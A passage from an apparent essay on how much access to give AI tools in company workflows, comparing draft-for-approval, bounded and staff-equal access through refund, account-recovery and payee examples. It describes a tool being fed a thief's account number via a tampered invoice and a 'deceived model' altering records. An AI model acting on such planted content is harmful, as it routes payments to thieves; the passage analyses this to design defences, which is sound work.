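For the refund, denying write access entirely is worthwhile only if the tool makes many more mistakes than employees do. A company that hasn't measured this yet could reasonably start by having the tool draft refunds for employees to approve.

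The first three positions differ much less for the locked-out owner than their supporters suggest. Under all of them, an owner with a saved code and a working phone gets back in, and one with neither must wait for an employee or may lose the account. Only a tool with the same access as a lenient employee would let the second owner in because of a convincing story, and it would also let in a thief who told the story equally well. If the company also stops its employees from making such exceptions, giving the tool the same access as staff amounts to bounded access.

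Adding a new payee shows the difference between the positions more clearly, because strong authentication doesn't solve the whole problem. Suppose an employee asks an internal tool to add a supplier from an emailed invoice, and a thief has put their own account number in the invoice. The tool enters that number. Code then requires two proofs of identity, which the employee supplies because they really are making the request. The thief's account is added as a payee even though every identity check passed.

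Bounded access handles this case only if one of the bounds checks the account number itself, for instance by requiring someone to call the supplier on a phone number already on file. Refusing write access doesn't solve the problem either if an employee copies the same account number from the invoice into a form. It does prevent a deceived model from changing a correct account number when entering it in the record. The phone call would catch that change as well as a wrong account number on the invoice.
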